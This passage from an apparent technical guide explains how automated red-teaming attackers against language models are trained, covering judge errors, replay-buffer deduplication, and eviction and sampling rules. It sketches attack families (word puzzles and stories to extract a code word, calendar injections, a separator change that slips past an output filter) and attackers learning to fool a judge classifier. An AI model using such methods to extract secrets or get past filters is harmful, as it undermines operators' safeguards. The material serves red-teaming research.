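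The filter on the judge's score causes the most trouble, because the attacker is trained to pass it. For targets with safety training, Lee and colleagues normally used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe conversations, as the judge. In one experiment they used a hate speech classifier instead, and the attacker soon found prompts that scored highly even though the target, Llama-2-7b-chat, had refused. Of the four examples they print, three scored between 0.90 and 0.96 and one scored 0.72, so all four would have passed the threshold of 0.7 they set for their second collection. Llama Guard scored the same exchanges between 0.00 and 0.02. Four selected examples do not give an error rate, but they show how a store can fill with refusals. Two other training methods exploited the classifier in the same way.

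A judge can also fill a store with errors without any help from the attacker. Suppose 200 of 10,000 episodes, or 2%, are true successes. The judge recognises 90% of true successes, which is its *sensitivity*, and wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes, which is its *false positive rate*. It admits 180 true successes and 294 failures. Of the 474 admitted episodes, only 38% are real, even though the judge was right about 97% of all episodes. In general, with π for the share of true successes, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate, the share of admitted episodes that are real is

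$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

This share, called *precision*, rises as the attacker improves. If 60% of attacks succeed, the same judge admits 5,400 true successes and 120 failures, so 98% of the admitted episodes are true successes. The oldest part of a store is therefore likely to contain the highest proportion of false successes.

Judges whose error rates have been measured have similar problems. In one of Mu's datasets, human labellers counted 73 of the 330 replies as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, classified 85.5% of the replies correctly, but only 64.7% of those it counted as successes were real successes. The best of the six judges, JADES, splits a request into parts and scores the answer to each. It had a false positive rate of 3.9%, and its published scores imply a sensitivity of about 92%. At these rates, JADES would admit about 565 of the 10,000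 episodes above, and only a third of those would be real successes. This estimate is rough because Mu's dataset leaves out plain refusals, which are how most failed attacks end.

Sending the 474 admitted episodes to a second judge may do little to improve precision, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If the second judge had the same error rates as the first and made its errors independently, it would keep 162 true successes and about 9 failures, raising precision to 95%. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one judge had already counted as harmful, and on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The first judge had already removed the easy refusals, so the other judges may still be useful on ordinary replies. A second judge that guessed at random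 would halve the store and leave its precision at 38%.

Human labels are more useful here. If people check a random 100 of the 474 admitted episodes, they can estimate the precision to within about ten percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the measured success rate by multiplying it by the precision. In the example, 4.74% times 0.38 gives 1.8%, close to the true 2%. The difference comes from the 20 successes that the judge missed.

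Those 20 are much harder to find because they make up only 0.2% of the 9,526 rejected episodes. A random check of 200 rejections would probably find none. The audit in *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) found no missed successes for either of two judges of attacks on tool-using agents. Checkers examined equal numbers of judged successes and failures for each judge, and agreed with 94% and 98% of the verdicts. Every disagreement was a false success, so about 12% and 4% of the judged successes were wrong. The paper cautions that missed successes could still exist outside the samples.

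False successes are also more common for some attack families than others. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a finding that two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other targets. It also suggests that attacks ending in nonsense text may confuse the target into replies that judges wrongly count as successes. A filter based on such a judge would admit too many episodes from these attacks. Precision therefore needs checking separately for each family and target.

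### Breaks of the wrong rule

A reply can be harmful and still not achieve the goal. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which the goal is a chocolate-cake recipe. The reply gives a person's email address and phone number but no recipe, and the judge records a break. If this episode enters the store, the attacker learns the wrong way to pursue the goal, and a target trained on it may learn to refuse requests for cake.

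Liu and colleagues' judge, Opus 4.8, had instructions to reject breaks that belonged to another policy, but it still accepted some. They searched its written reasons for signs of this error and found 274 suspected cases. One author reviewed them and confirmed that the attack had missed its goal in all 274. Jev rejected 223 of these, or 81.4%. The test contains only false successes, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%. It also doesn't measure how common the error is.

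Liu and colleagues separately tested whether cheaper models could replace Opus. They compared each model's verdicts with Opus's, using a stored collection of about 60,500 turns that Opus had scored. Besides Jev, they tested CLM-8B, which matches a description of a situation to possible decisions, and Laya, a small model, before and after training it on Opus's labels.

| Substitute judge | Agreement with Opus | Share of its breaks that Opus also counted | Share of Opus's breaks that it found |
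|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 80.3% | 98.9% | 66.5% |
| Laya, before training | 52.7% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
| Laya, after training | 92.3% | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| CLM-8B | 69.3% | 66.8% | 90.0% |

Trained Laya seems the best substitute, but agreement with Opus doesn't guarantee correctness, since a model that matched Opus perfectly would also repeat its 274 false successes. Jev rejected a third of the breaks Opus counted, but we can't tell from the table how many of those rejections were correct. Liu and colleagues did not test Laya or CLM-8B on the 274 cases.

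The agreement rates are not fully comparable either, because the test sets had different shares of breaks. The three columns together imply that Opus counted more than half of Jev's and CLM-8B's test turns as breaks, but only about a fifth of Laya's. Laya's test also held out individual attacks but not whole training runs, so the test attacks may resemble those Laya learned from. All the results come from one financial setting, and nobody has yet trained an attacker with one of the substitutes to see whether the attacker learns better.

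### Lucky scores

Even a perfect judge can admit weak attacks, because a target may reply differently each time. Suppose a developer tries each attack five times and admits it if at least three tries succeed. The attacker has written 10,000 attacks that truly work 20% of the time and 200 that work 80% of the time. A weak attack passes with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.2^3\,0.8^2+\binom{5}{4}0.2^4\,0.8+0.2^5\approx 0.058$$

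and a strong one with probability 0.942. The store receives about 579 weak attacks and 188 strong ones, so three quarters of it is weak. Its recorded scores give no warning of this. They average 67%, while the admitted attacks really work about 35% of the time.

To correct the inflated scores, the developer can test the 767 admitted attacks again with fresh replies and replace their original scores. This adds about 3,800 queries to the original 51,000. If the developer applies the same rule to the new scores, about 34 weak attacks and 177 strong ones remain. The remaining attacks' scores will again be somewhat too high, because the developer used them for selection. Keeping all 767 attacks with their new scores avoids this.

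If a single success is enough for admission, more tries make a failed attack more likely to enter the store. With a false positive rate of 3% and independent errors, an attack that never works has a 95% chance of at least one recorded success in 100 tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes this effect in Best-of-N, an attack that may try up to 10,000 variations of one request. The effect is milder in long dialogues. Guo and colleagues require only one high score in up to five turns, so a 3% error rate per turn would become 14% over a five-turn dialogue.

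Replay repeats these scoring errors, which is the danger Lin saw in replaying one experience too often. An attacker that trains only on fresh episodes learns from a lucky score once. But suppose an attack that works about 20% of the time enters the store with three successes in five tries, and the trainer draws it 20 times. The attacker then learns as if the attack had succeeded in 60 of 100 tries, instead of about 20. The error affects training until someone scores the entry again or removes it.

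### Groups whose rewards do not vary

Some filters reject a whole group of attacks on the same goal. Liu and colleagues exclude groups left too small, for instance by failed measurements, and groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.001. They also remove near-duplicate attacks with MinHash, which quickly estimates how much two texts overlap.

Excluding a uniform group barely changes the current update, since the group's attacks have advantages at or near zero. But it also removes from the store the goals that the attacker always fails or always achieves. If each attack has a 2% chance of success and each group has 12 attacks, about 78% of groups will contain no success and be excluded. About 9% of the attacks in the remaining groups succeed, so a success rate calculated from the filtered store will be more than four times the true rate.

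Graded scores keep some of these groups from being filtered out. Liu and colleagues' judge can give a partly cooperative reply a lower compliance score than a flat refusal, so the rewards differ and the attacker can learn which failure came closest to succeeding. But the difference may be noise, and a threshold of 0.001 removes very little of it. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation would turn that noise into large advantages, so Liu and colleagues first add 0.1 to the standard deviation.

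Skipping uniform groups when building a training batch is safer than deleting them, because a group whose attacks all fail against the current target may contain some that work against another.

### Successes, failures and borderline cases

Keeping only successes gives a small collection that people can inspect and that suits training by imitation, which treats every example as something to copy. Lee and colleagues' second collection is one example. It held 9,021 attacks for Llama-2-7b-chat, and 62.7% of the prompts from the attacker trained on it succeeded. But the store is empty if the attacker finds no successes, which is when it most needs something to learn from. When Lee and colleagues instead collected attacks using PPO with a novelty bonus, none passed the filter, so they had nothing to train on.

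Replay still requires failed attacks, but most of them end in plain refusals that add little. The buffer can keep a random tenth of these refusals, as long as the store records that fraction and training gives each one kept ten times the weight.

A higher score among successful attacks does not necessarily mean a better attack. Zhao and colleagues argue that an attack with a harm score of 0.96 is hardly more useful than one with 0.83, because the classifier is imperfect and people might find the lower-scoring reply more harmful. They therefore train the attacker to keep its average score above a threshold and reward it for variety rather than further harm. The weight on the harm score rises when the average is below the threshold and drops when it is above.

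Zhao and colleagues compared DiveR-CT with an older method that maximises harm and adds a bonus for novelty. When both methods succeeded about 87% of the time, DiveR-CT scored 0.75 on a measure of varied wording and the older method scored 0.57. They also scored the attacks with a second classifier that was not used in training. An attacker trained only to maximise harm did much worse on this classifier than on the one it had trained against. DiveR-CT kept more of its success than the older method at high, medium and low success rates, which is consistent with the threshold giving the attacker less reason to exploit a classifier's mistakes. However, DiveR-CT also uses a different novelty bonus, so the threshold may not explain all of the improvement. Giving the older method the new bonus closed part of the gap in variety.

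For an attack set, the argument supports admitting every attack above a threshold and weighting them all equally. It does not help with attacks close to the threshold. With a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite decisions but may differ only by chance. A developer can put attacks scoring between, say, 0.3 and 0.7 in a separate view and test them again with new replies before deciding whether to admit them. If the judge's errors are mostly near misses, this band is also a better place to look for missed successes than a random sample of rejections. The refusals that the hate-speech classifier scored at 0.90 or more were far from the threshold, so only a different judge or a human reader would have caught them.

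## Removing duplicates and what removal changes

An attacker whose range of attacks has started to narrow repeats itself with small changes, so even a well-filtered store may hold little variety. The recipe assistant's 90 successful word puzzles, for example, could be a dozen puzzles with different punctuation and a few swapped words. To remove the extra copies, a developer has to choose a similarity measure and a threshold above which an attack counts as a *near-duplicate* of a stored one. Removing near-duplicates changes how much each attack influences training, which can improve the attack set but distort what the attacker learns.

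### Finding duplicates, from strict to loose

The strictest method finds only exact copies. A program normalises each attack, for instance by converting it to lower case and removing extra spaces, then hashes the result and looks for repeated hashes. The store should still keep the original text, because an attack may depend on odd spacing or capital letters to work.

A looser method compares *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The *Jaccard similarity* *s* of two attacks is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either. An attack of 20 different words contains 16 five-word runs. Replacing a word in the middle changes five of them, so the old and new versions share 11 of 21 distinct runs, and *s* is 0.52.

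Calculating *s* for every pair is slow in a large collection. *MinHash* estimates it by applying a hash function to all the n-grams in a text and keeping the smallest value. The smallest value across two texts is equally likely to come from any of their n-grams, and both texts have it only if it comes from a shared one, so their smallest values match with probability *s*. A hundred hash functions give each text a signature of 100 numbers. *Locality-sensitive hashing* then divides the signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers, and treats two texts as a possible match if they agree on every number in at least one band. The probability of a match is

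$$1-(1-s^r)^b$$

With *r* = 5 and *b* = 20, the chance that a pair is flagged as a possible match is about 5% at *s* = 0.3, 47% at 0.5 and 99.96% at 0.8. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used 450 bands of 20 numbers on large text collections, which raises the chance to 99.5% at 0.8 but only 0.04% at 0.5. They then calculated the *edit similarity* of each possible match and counted pairs above 0.8 as duplicates. To calculate edit similarity, divide the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtract the result from 1.

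These settings do not suit short attacks. Changing one word in a 500-word page leaves *s* at 0.98, but the same change to a 20-word attack lowers it to 0.52, and 450 bands of 20 would then find the match about once in a thousand times. Runs of three words work better because they raise *s* to 0.71, and 20 bands of 5 then find the match 98% of the time.

Measures based on shared words cannot detect a thorough paraphrase. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) uses embeddings of texts or images instead. It sorts the vectors into thousands of clusters, calculates the cosine similarity of every pair within a cluster, and treats pairs above a threshold as duplicates. Clustering saves computation on hundreds of millions of items. One of Tava's runs, with 36,864 attacks, has about 680 million pairs, few enough to compare on a graphics processor without clustering.

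Pairs still have to be turned into groups. In greedy clustering, the first attack starts a group, and each later one joins an existing group if it is similar enough to that group's first member, or starts its own. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with a threshold of 0.7 to count distinct successes. The order of the attacks can change the result. Suppose B has a similarity of 0.75 to both A and C, but A and C have a similarity of 0.5. The order A, B, C gives two groups, while B, A, C gives one. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues instead put texts in the same group whenever a chain of matches connects them. That removes the dependence on order, but an attack rewritten 20 times in small steps would share a group with its last version, even if the two had little in common.

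The loosest methods group attacks by family or outcome. They might count all word puzzles as one attack, or all injections that make an agent create the same file. These groups are useful for listing a target's faults but too coarse for deciding which episodes to delete, since two attacks can produce the same file by exploiting different weaknesses.

### Comparing conversations and tool use

Much of the text in a conversation or agent episode does not come from the attacker. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of training data for language models, calls "duplicate" a poorly defined term, partly because otherwise unique documents can share long standard passages. Agent episodes have the same problem. If two episodes share 2,000 words of instructions and tool output but contain unrelated 20-word injections, their Jaccard similarity on five-word sequences is about 0.98.

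Length can also cause false matches. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that SimHash, another method that gives similar texts similar hashes, wrongly matched long documents in a multilingual text collection. For documents over 6,000 characters, the collection's developers searched for long shared passages instead.

For conversations, a program can compare only the attacker's messages, in order, and count two conversations as duplicates only if every pair of messages matches. Averaging similarity over the turns would be too lenient, because two five-turn conversations with the same first four messages would score at least 0.8 even if the fifth message makes one succeed and the other fail. Such pairs are common in the tree-based training of Guo and colleagues, where several conversations branch from one opening.

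For tool-using agents, duplicate checks can compare the injected string, its location, the user's request and the sequence of tool calls, with placeholders replacing details such as dates and file names. These rules adapt document deduplication methods to episodes and need testing on real episodes.

Which parts of two episodes to compare when looking for duplicates also depends on how the episodes will be used. If an attacker writes INJECTION-1 twice without seeing the calendars that will contain it, the two episodes are duplicates for the purpose of training the attacker. But the target receives a different input each time and has to recognise the injection in both calendars, so the attack set may need both episodes.

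### From the attacker's distribution to a flat one

The full log reflects the attacker's own distribution. An attack that it writes half the time fills about half of the log. If *p* is the probability of writing a particular attack, and the attacker writes *n* attacks in all, the expected number of entries for that attack falls from *np* to

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

after deduplication. With 1,000 attacks, one with a probability of 0.5 drops from about 500 entries to 1. One with a probability of 0.001 drops from 1 entry, on average, to 0.63. The first attack was 500 times as common as the second and is now only 1.6 times as common. As the log grows, the distribution becomes flat over distinct attacks.

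Deduplication distorts an on-policy gradient, which should average over attacks in proportion to how often the current attacker writes them, because an attack it writes often then counts no more than one it wrote once. Trajectory balance is less sensitive because, as Bartoldson and colleagues explain, it can learn from any distribution that gives every attack some chance of appearing. Deduplication therefore doesn't change its optimum, a guarantee GRPO lacks, although the mix of data can still affect how training approaches that optimum.

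A flat distribution also gives rare mistakes more influence. *FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on a multilingual web collection, cites a claim that removing more than the largest groups of duplicates can harm a model by increasing the share of unique but low-quality pages. In an attack store, the unique entries may include false successes. Suppose that 92 of 100 recorded successes are copies of one working puzzle, and the other 8 are one-off attacks, 4 of which the judge wrongly marked as successes. False successes make up 4% of the entries before deduplication and 44% afterwards. Deduplication lowers their share instead if the attacker has found a flaw in the judge and repeats one false success many times.

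Deduplication can also hide mode collapse. When Kwon and colleagues trained an attacker with PPO, about 92% of its 1,024 test attacks succeeded, but they formed only three groups on average. A store with one entry per group would not show that the attacker had written more than 900 versions of three attacks. The problem is worse over a long run, because varied attacks from early updates remain in the store after the attacker has stopped writing them. Deduplication ensures that the entries differ, so their average similarity reveals little about the current attacker. The share of new attacks rejected as duplicates is more informative, and if it rises from 30% to 95%, the attacker is probably producing a narrower range of attacks.

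A flat distribution may suit the attack set, but weighting each distinct attack equally can still leave attack families unevenly represented. If deduplication leaves 30 different puzzles and 4 translation requests, puzzles still make up 88% of the set.

### Deduplicating a group before or after scoring

Liu and colleagues remove near-duplicates with MinHash in every round, before they calculate advantages. The order matters because an attack's advantage depends on the rest of its group. With *r* for the reward and sd for the standard deviation, their version is

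$$A=\frac{r-\text{mean}}{\text{sd}+0.1}$$

Suppose 8 of a group's 12 attacks are near-copies that succeed, with a reward of 1, and the other 4 are distinct attacks that fail, with a reward of 0.

| Treatment | Attacks used | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 8 successes, 4 failures | 0.58 | −1.17 | 0 |
| Removal, then advantages | 1 success, 4 failures | 1.60 | −0.40 | 0 |
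| Advantages, then removal | 1 success, 4 failures | 0.58 | −1.17 | −4.1 |

Removing seven copies first nearly triples the advantage of the remaining one. But the eight copies had a combined advantage of about 4.7, so training now reinforces the puzzle only a third as strongly, which slows the feedback loop behind mode collapse. The four failures also have only a third of their previous weight.

If the advantages are computed before duplicates are removed, the remaining ones no longer sum to zero, and most of the update pushes the attacker away from the four distinct failures. This makes other attacks more likely. In a simple model where the attacker chooses from a fixed list, the attacks that are already likely gain the most probability, so computing advantages first could strengthen the habit that deduplication was meant to weaken.

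The order that Liu and colleagues use avoids this problem but creates others. Suppose that the eight near-copies fail and the four distinct attacks succeed. Without deduplication, each success has an advantage of 1.17. If deduplication first removes seven of the failures, four of the remaining five attacks succeed, and each success has an advantage of only 0.40. Deduplication therefore cuts the advantage of each success by about two thirds, even though these successes differ from the attack that the attacker keeps repeating and failing with.

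Removing duplicates can also leave a group too small to use. For example, a group of eleven near-copies and one other attack shrinks to two attacks, which may be fewer than the minimum that Liu and colleagues require. The groups with the most repetition are then the most likely to disappear from training.

Deduplication also changes what a success rate measures. In the table's example, 8 of 12 attacks succeeded (67%), but only 1 of 5 distinct attacks did (20%). The first figure estimates how often the attacker succeeds, and the second estimates what share of its distinct attacks work. A developer who compares the raw rate from one run with the deduplicated rate from another may see a difference where none exists.

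Liu and colleagues don't report their n-gram length or MinHash threshold, so it is hard to tell how many attacks the deduplication step removes. They acknowledge that the step does not stop goals from repeating, and that a successful tactic can still crowd out others. For example, an attacker can use the same kind of story in many wordings that share few n-grams.

### What to do with the copies

Deletion saves the most space but loses the number of copies and their separate scores. Merging keeps one text with a count and a summary of the scores. A developer can also keep all the copies and give each a weight of 1 divided by the size of its group. Eight near-copies then have the same total weight as one unique attack, but training still uses all eight wordings and outcomes. The developer can restore the original distribution by removing the weights.

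A count also allows weights between these extremes. FineWeb2's developers keep one page from each group of duplicates, record the group's size with it, and later repeat some pages up to ten times. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of Portuguese web text, gives larger groups more weight but limits the weight of the largest, which are often spam. The training data for the language model *K2-V2* (2025) repeat a page three times if it had two to five copies, but only ten times if it had more than 1,000. In the recipe example, weighting 90 puzzles and 10 translation requests by the square roots of their counts would make puzzles 75% of the data, between the original 90% and the 50% of an equal split.

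The number of copies of a web document is a weak sign of its quality. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), a study of how often to repeat training documents, notes that high-quality documents do not necessarily appear many times. The number of copies is an even weaker sign in an attack store, because a high count may only show that the attacker got stuck and kept writing the same attack.

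Abbas and colleagues found that the choice of which duplicate to keep barely affected the accuracy of image models. They kept the most typical, the least typical or a random item from each group of duplicates, and models trained on the resulting collections scored between 66.7% and 66.9% on a standard test. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) kept the video with the highest resolution and removed about 30% of the training data.

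An attack's score is partly luck, so keeping the best score among duplicates overstates how often the attack works. With eight copies of an attack that works 20% of the time, this rule would record a success 83% of the time. Keeping the newest copy, as Bartoldson and colleagues do, avoids this bias and gives a more recent score, but still from only one trial. A merged entry that records two successes in eight trials is more accurate, provided that all eight used the same versions of the target and the judge. Otherwise, the entry mixes current scores with outdated ones.

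### When to remove them

A replay buffer can reject copies as they arrive, which saves memory but makes the first version hard to replace. Kwon and colleagues use a buffer of 1,000 attacks that admits a new attack only if its cosine similarity to those already stored is below 0.4. This is much stricter than the 0.7 limit they use to count distinct successes. If both limits apply to the same embeddings, two attacks with a similarity of 0.5 count as different in the evaluation but cannot both enter the buffer. An attack also needs a log reward above −2.5 (a reward of about 0.08) to enter. Unless the buffer replaces weaker entries, an attack that scored 0.1 could keep out a later version that scored 0.9.

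A buffer that grows during training also needs a deduplication method that can add new items without comparing the whole collection again. Researchers are still working on this problem. *PUFFER* (2026), for example, presents a way to find near-duplicates in text collections that keep changing.

Removing copies during sampling is easier to reverse because the log keeps every episode, and the trainer only limits how many members of a group can enter one batch. A batch may still contain repeats if the attacker has produced too few distinct attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues generate more outputs per prompt than they need for an update, partly because independent samples can repeat each other. If there are still too few unique outputs, they draw some of them more than once.

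Removing copies when exporting the attack set leaves the attacker's data unchanged. The program should then also check that no test attack has a near-duplicate among the training attacks. *SEDD* (2025), a study of faster deduplication, describes this problem in language-model data. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found that 4.6% of the validation documents in C4, a large web collection, had a near-duplicate in the training set. They also tested Transformer-XL, a language model trained on a different collection. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 10.1 on test examples with a near-duplicate in the training data and 23.6 on unique ones. When a text appeared in both sets, they removed only the training copy. The same rule suits attack sets because it keeps the test fixed while the training data change.

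### False merges and missed paraphrases

A small edit can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Suppose ATTACK-3 and ATTACK-4 both ask the recipe assistant to spell out its code word, but with different separators between the letters, and the assistant's output filter catches only the response to ATTACK-3. An embedding method would probably treat them as duplicates and keep only one. Dropping ATTACK-4 would remove a working attack, while dropping ATTACK-3 would leave the attacker unable to compare the two and see which change got past the filter.

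Removing near-duplicates is less risky in web text than in attack data. Abbas and colleagues found that at strict thresholds their method removed C4 pages built from a template, with only a few words changed, such as a place or a name. Losing such pages does a language model little harm, but in an attack, changing a few words may determine whether it succeeds.

Merging only attacks with the same verdict distorts their recorded success rates. If a developer sends one attack ten times and it succeeds twice, keeping one success and one failure changes its recorded success rate from 20% to 50%. When there are two versions of an attack, it is better to test each several more times and pool their results only if their success rates are similar.

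Missed paraphrases cause the opposite problem. *CuraWeb* (2026), a method for preparing web data, first removes texts that share many n-grams, then uses embeddings to find texts with similar content but different wording. Embeddings may still miss a repeated attack method, because they often reflect the topic more strongly than the method. For example, a puzzle may seem similar to a translation request about the same code word but unrelated to the same puzzle about a different secret. Replacing the words of the goal with a placeholder before embedding each attack can reduce this problem.

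False merges remove too many attacks that rely on small changes to characters or spelling, while missed paraphrases leave in too many that can be worded in almost any way, such as stories. A deduplicated set can therefore still overrepresent fiction, the method that came to dominate Tava's runs.

The threshold determines how common each error is. Abbas and colleagues chose theirs to produce a dataset of the desired size, which controls how much compute training takes but not the number of false merges. CuraWeb uses a weighted vote for pairs with a similarity between 0.90 and 1, because a fixed threshold such as 0.95 removed too many useful documents. Red-teamers can also test a threshold by taking pairs of attacks with similarity just above and just below it, sending both attacks in each pair to the target, and counting how often the outcomes differ.

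### Evidence from language-model training

Most evidence on deduplication comes from training language models. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 61,000 times in C4. A model trained for one pass on the original collection copied about 1.9% of its unprompted output from the training data, in passages of at least 50 tokens. Removing near-duplicates reduced this to about 0.2% without making the model worse at predicting text. Abbas and colleagues removed half of a collection of 440 million images, and the accuracy of a model trained on the rest fell by less than half a percentage point. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that removing near-duplicates within each of 96 snapshots of the web improved benchmark results.

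The finding about copying probably applies to attackers trained by imitation, such as the one Lee, Kim and colleagues trained on their collected successful attacks. With many near-copies in its data, such an attacker would be more likely to reproduce them than to write new attacks. The results on quality are less relevant to reinforcement learning, because web pages have no rewards and their copies do not come from the model being trained. Even for web text, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues did not investigate the negative consequences of deduplication.

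*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the definition of a duplicate should depend on the model. The paper compared 1,000 documents with altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German, and measured how similarly each pair changed a model's weights. In weak models, the changes depended mostly on surface features such as language and capital letters. As models became more capable, a document and its translation produced more similar changes, so the translation added less new information. A store of translated attacks might therefore be varied for a small attacker but repetitive for a large target.

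Kazdan and colleagues also estimate how many independent examples a collection is worth. In their formula, *n* is the number of examples, $w_z$ is the share with meaning *z*, and ρ is the average similarity between the weight changes from two different texts with the same meaning:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K_{\text{eff}}},\qquad K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_z w_z^2}$$

If each family in the recipe example counts as one meaning, the 90 puzzles and 10 translation requests give a $K_{\text{eff}}$ of 1.22. The 100 successes are equivalent to about 11 independent examples for a model with ρ = 0.1, and about 2.4 for one with ρ = 0.5. The true numbers are probably lower, because the formula treats texts with different meanings as unrelated, but all these attacks have the same goal. Attack stores may also become repetitive sooner than web text does. Kazdan and colleagues found that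 near-duplicates began to accumulate unusually fast in a collection written entirely by language models when it was about a tenth of the size at which this happened in ordinary web text.

None of the red-teaming studies cited so far isolates the effect of deduplication. Liu and colleagues do not compare runs with and without their MinHash step. Kwon and colleagues test their training loss, noisy-reward filter and fluency filter separately, but not the similarity limit on their buffer. A direct test would train the same attacker without removing duplicates, with duplicates removed before computing the advantages, and with duplicates removed afterward, using several seeds for each. The comparison would need the full logs rather than the deduplicated stores.

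## Choosing what to keep and what to replay

Even after filtering and deduplication, a long run can produce more attacks than the replay buffer's *capacity*, the maximum number of episodes it can hold. When the buffer is full, an *eviction rule* determines which episodes to remove. A *sampling rule* determines which of the remaining episodes enter each training batch. Sampling can compensate for uneven proportions of attack families in the buffer, but it can't bring back a family that the eviction rule has removed. Rebuilding the buffer from the permanent log would not undo the training that the attacker has already done without that family.

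### Capacity and eviction

Capacity is easiest to judge as a length of time. If an attacker adds 100 attacks per update to a buffer of 10,000 that drops the oldest first, the buffer covers the last 100 updates, and its average staleness is about 50 updates. Doubling the number of processes that write attacks halves this history at the same capacity.

A developer who wants a sample of the whole run can use *reservoir sampling*. The program fills the buffer with the first *N* attacks, then admits the *t*-th attack with probability *N*/*t*, replacing a random entry. After *t* attacks, each one has the same chance, *N*/*t*, of being in the buffer. After 1,000 updates in the example above, the buffer would hold a random tenth of all the attacks, with an average staleness of about 500.

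The other common rules depend on an attack's content or score. One removes the attack with the lowest reward, and another keeps the best few attacks from each family.

Suppose a buffer for the recipe assistant is full, with 1,000 attacks. It holds 700 word puzzles with a reward of 0.9 each, 250 stories with a reward of 0.7 each and 50 translation requests with a reward of 0.5 each. The attacker then writes another 1,000 attacks, either in the same proportions or, if it has collapsed, only puzzles. The table shows how many attacks of each type the buffer then holds.

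| Eviction rule | New attacks in the same proportions | New attacks all puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest | 700, 250, 50 | 1,000, 0, 0 |
| Keep a uniform random sample of all history | 700, 250, 50 | 850, 125, 25 |
| Drop the lowest reward | 1,000, 0, 0 | 1,000, 0, 0 |
| Keep the best 333 in each family | 333, 333, 100 | 333, 250, 50 |

If the buffer drops its oldest trajectories, it holds only recent attacks, so it becomes less diverse when the attacker does. Keeping a uniform sample of all past trajectories slows this loss of diversity, but rare attack families stay as rare as they were in the history, and a growing share of the sample comes from attackers unlike the current one. Keeping the best trajectories in each family protects rare families but depends on correct labels.

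Dropping the attack with the lowest reward removes the translation requests even if the attacker keeps writing them. With the original proportions, the buffer drops the last one after about 53 new attacks and holds only puzzles after about 429. Any new translation request then has the lowest reward in the buffer, so it is dropped before the attacker can replay it and improve on it. The rule also removes failed attacks, which replay needs for contrast, but a failed attack that the judge wrongly scored at 1 during the first update can stay until the end of the run. A buffer that drops the oldest attack would eventually discard it. A developer can spot this bias by plotting the lowest reward in the buffer, which will climb steadily, and the share of failures, which will fall towards zero.

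The algorithm published by Lee and colleagues adds each new attack to the replay buffer. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes two further rules for that buffer. It rejects an attack whose wording or embedding is too close to that of a stored one, and when it is full, it removes the attack of lowest quality. The similarity check stops copies of one puzzle from filling the buffer, but it would not stop 1,000 different puzzles from replacing every translation request.

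### Sampling rules

If the original 1,000 attacks are still in the buffer, the sampling rule can produce very different batches from them. Uniform sampling gives every attack the same probability. Softmax sampling favours high rewards. It gives attack *i*, with reward $r_i$, the probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}$$

where *T* is a temperature that controls how strongly the reward counts. Family balancing picks a family at random and then an attack within it.

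| Sampling rule | Puzzles | Stories | Translation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Softmax of reward, *T* = 0.1 | 95.3% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Balanced by family | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

At a temperature of 0.1, an attack with a reward 0.2 higher than another's is 7.4 times as likely to enter a batch. Puzzles have the highest reward and are the most numerous, so they fill almost the whole batch. With batches of 128 attacks, a translation request would appear about once in six batches. At a temperature of 1, the shares are 74.6%, 21.8% and 3.6%, close to those of uniform sampling. The right temperature depends on the scale of the reward, so it has to change if the developer rescales the judge's scores.

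Family balancing overuses attacks from small families. In 1,000 draws, each translation request appears 6.7 times on average and each puzzle about 0.5 times. If a few of the 50 translation requests got their scores through luck or a mistake by the judge, the attacker will replay each of them 14 times as often as a puzzle with the same problem. A cap on how often one attack can appear limits this problem but gives the small family less than an equal share. Counting how often each attack has entered a batch, as Reverb does for its items, shows whether a cap is needed.

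A developer can also keep old attacks but sample newer ones with higher probability. This keeps the batches close to what the current attacker writes, which matters for methods that work poorly with stale data. But like dropping the oldest attacks, it makes the batches less varied when the attacker starts writing a narrower range of attacks.

### Recency and reward in TBA

TBA, the asynchronous system of Bartoldson and colleagues, combines recency and reward. The trainer fills each place in a batch with probability *m* from recent attacks, meaning those added to the buffer at the last synchronisation. Otherwise, it samples from attacks of any age, favouring those with high rewards. In the red-teaming runs, the trainer and the processes that write attacks synchronised every 10 updates, so the recent attacks were at most 19 updates old. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that sampling only by reward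 can cause mode collapse, so they also consider a uniform choice that takes high-reward and low-reward attacks equally often.

One red-teaming system builds on Lee and colleagues' code, but uses a larger buffer and evicts the oldest attacks instead of those with the lowest reward. It was compared with the original system, which alternates between writing attacks and training on them. Each figure for variety and success comes from 1,024 attacks written after training.

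| Attacker and target | System | Processors | Hours | Average cosine distance | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, tuned GPT-2 | Original | 1 | 11.9 | 0.65 | 96.6% |
| | TBA | 4 | 1.7 | 0.42 | 94.5% |
| | TBA | 16 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 96% |
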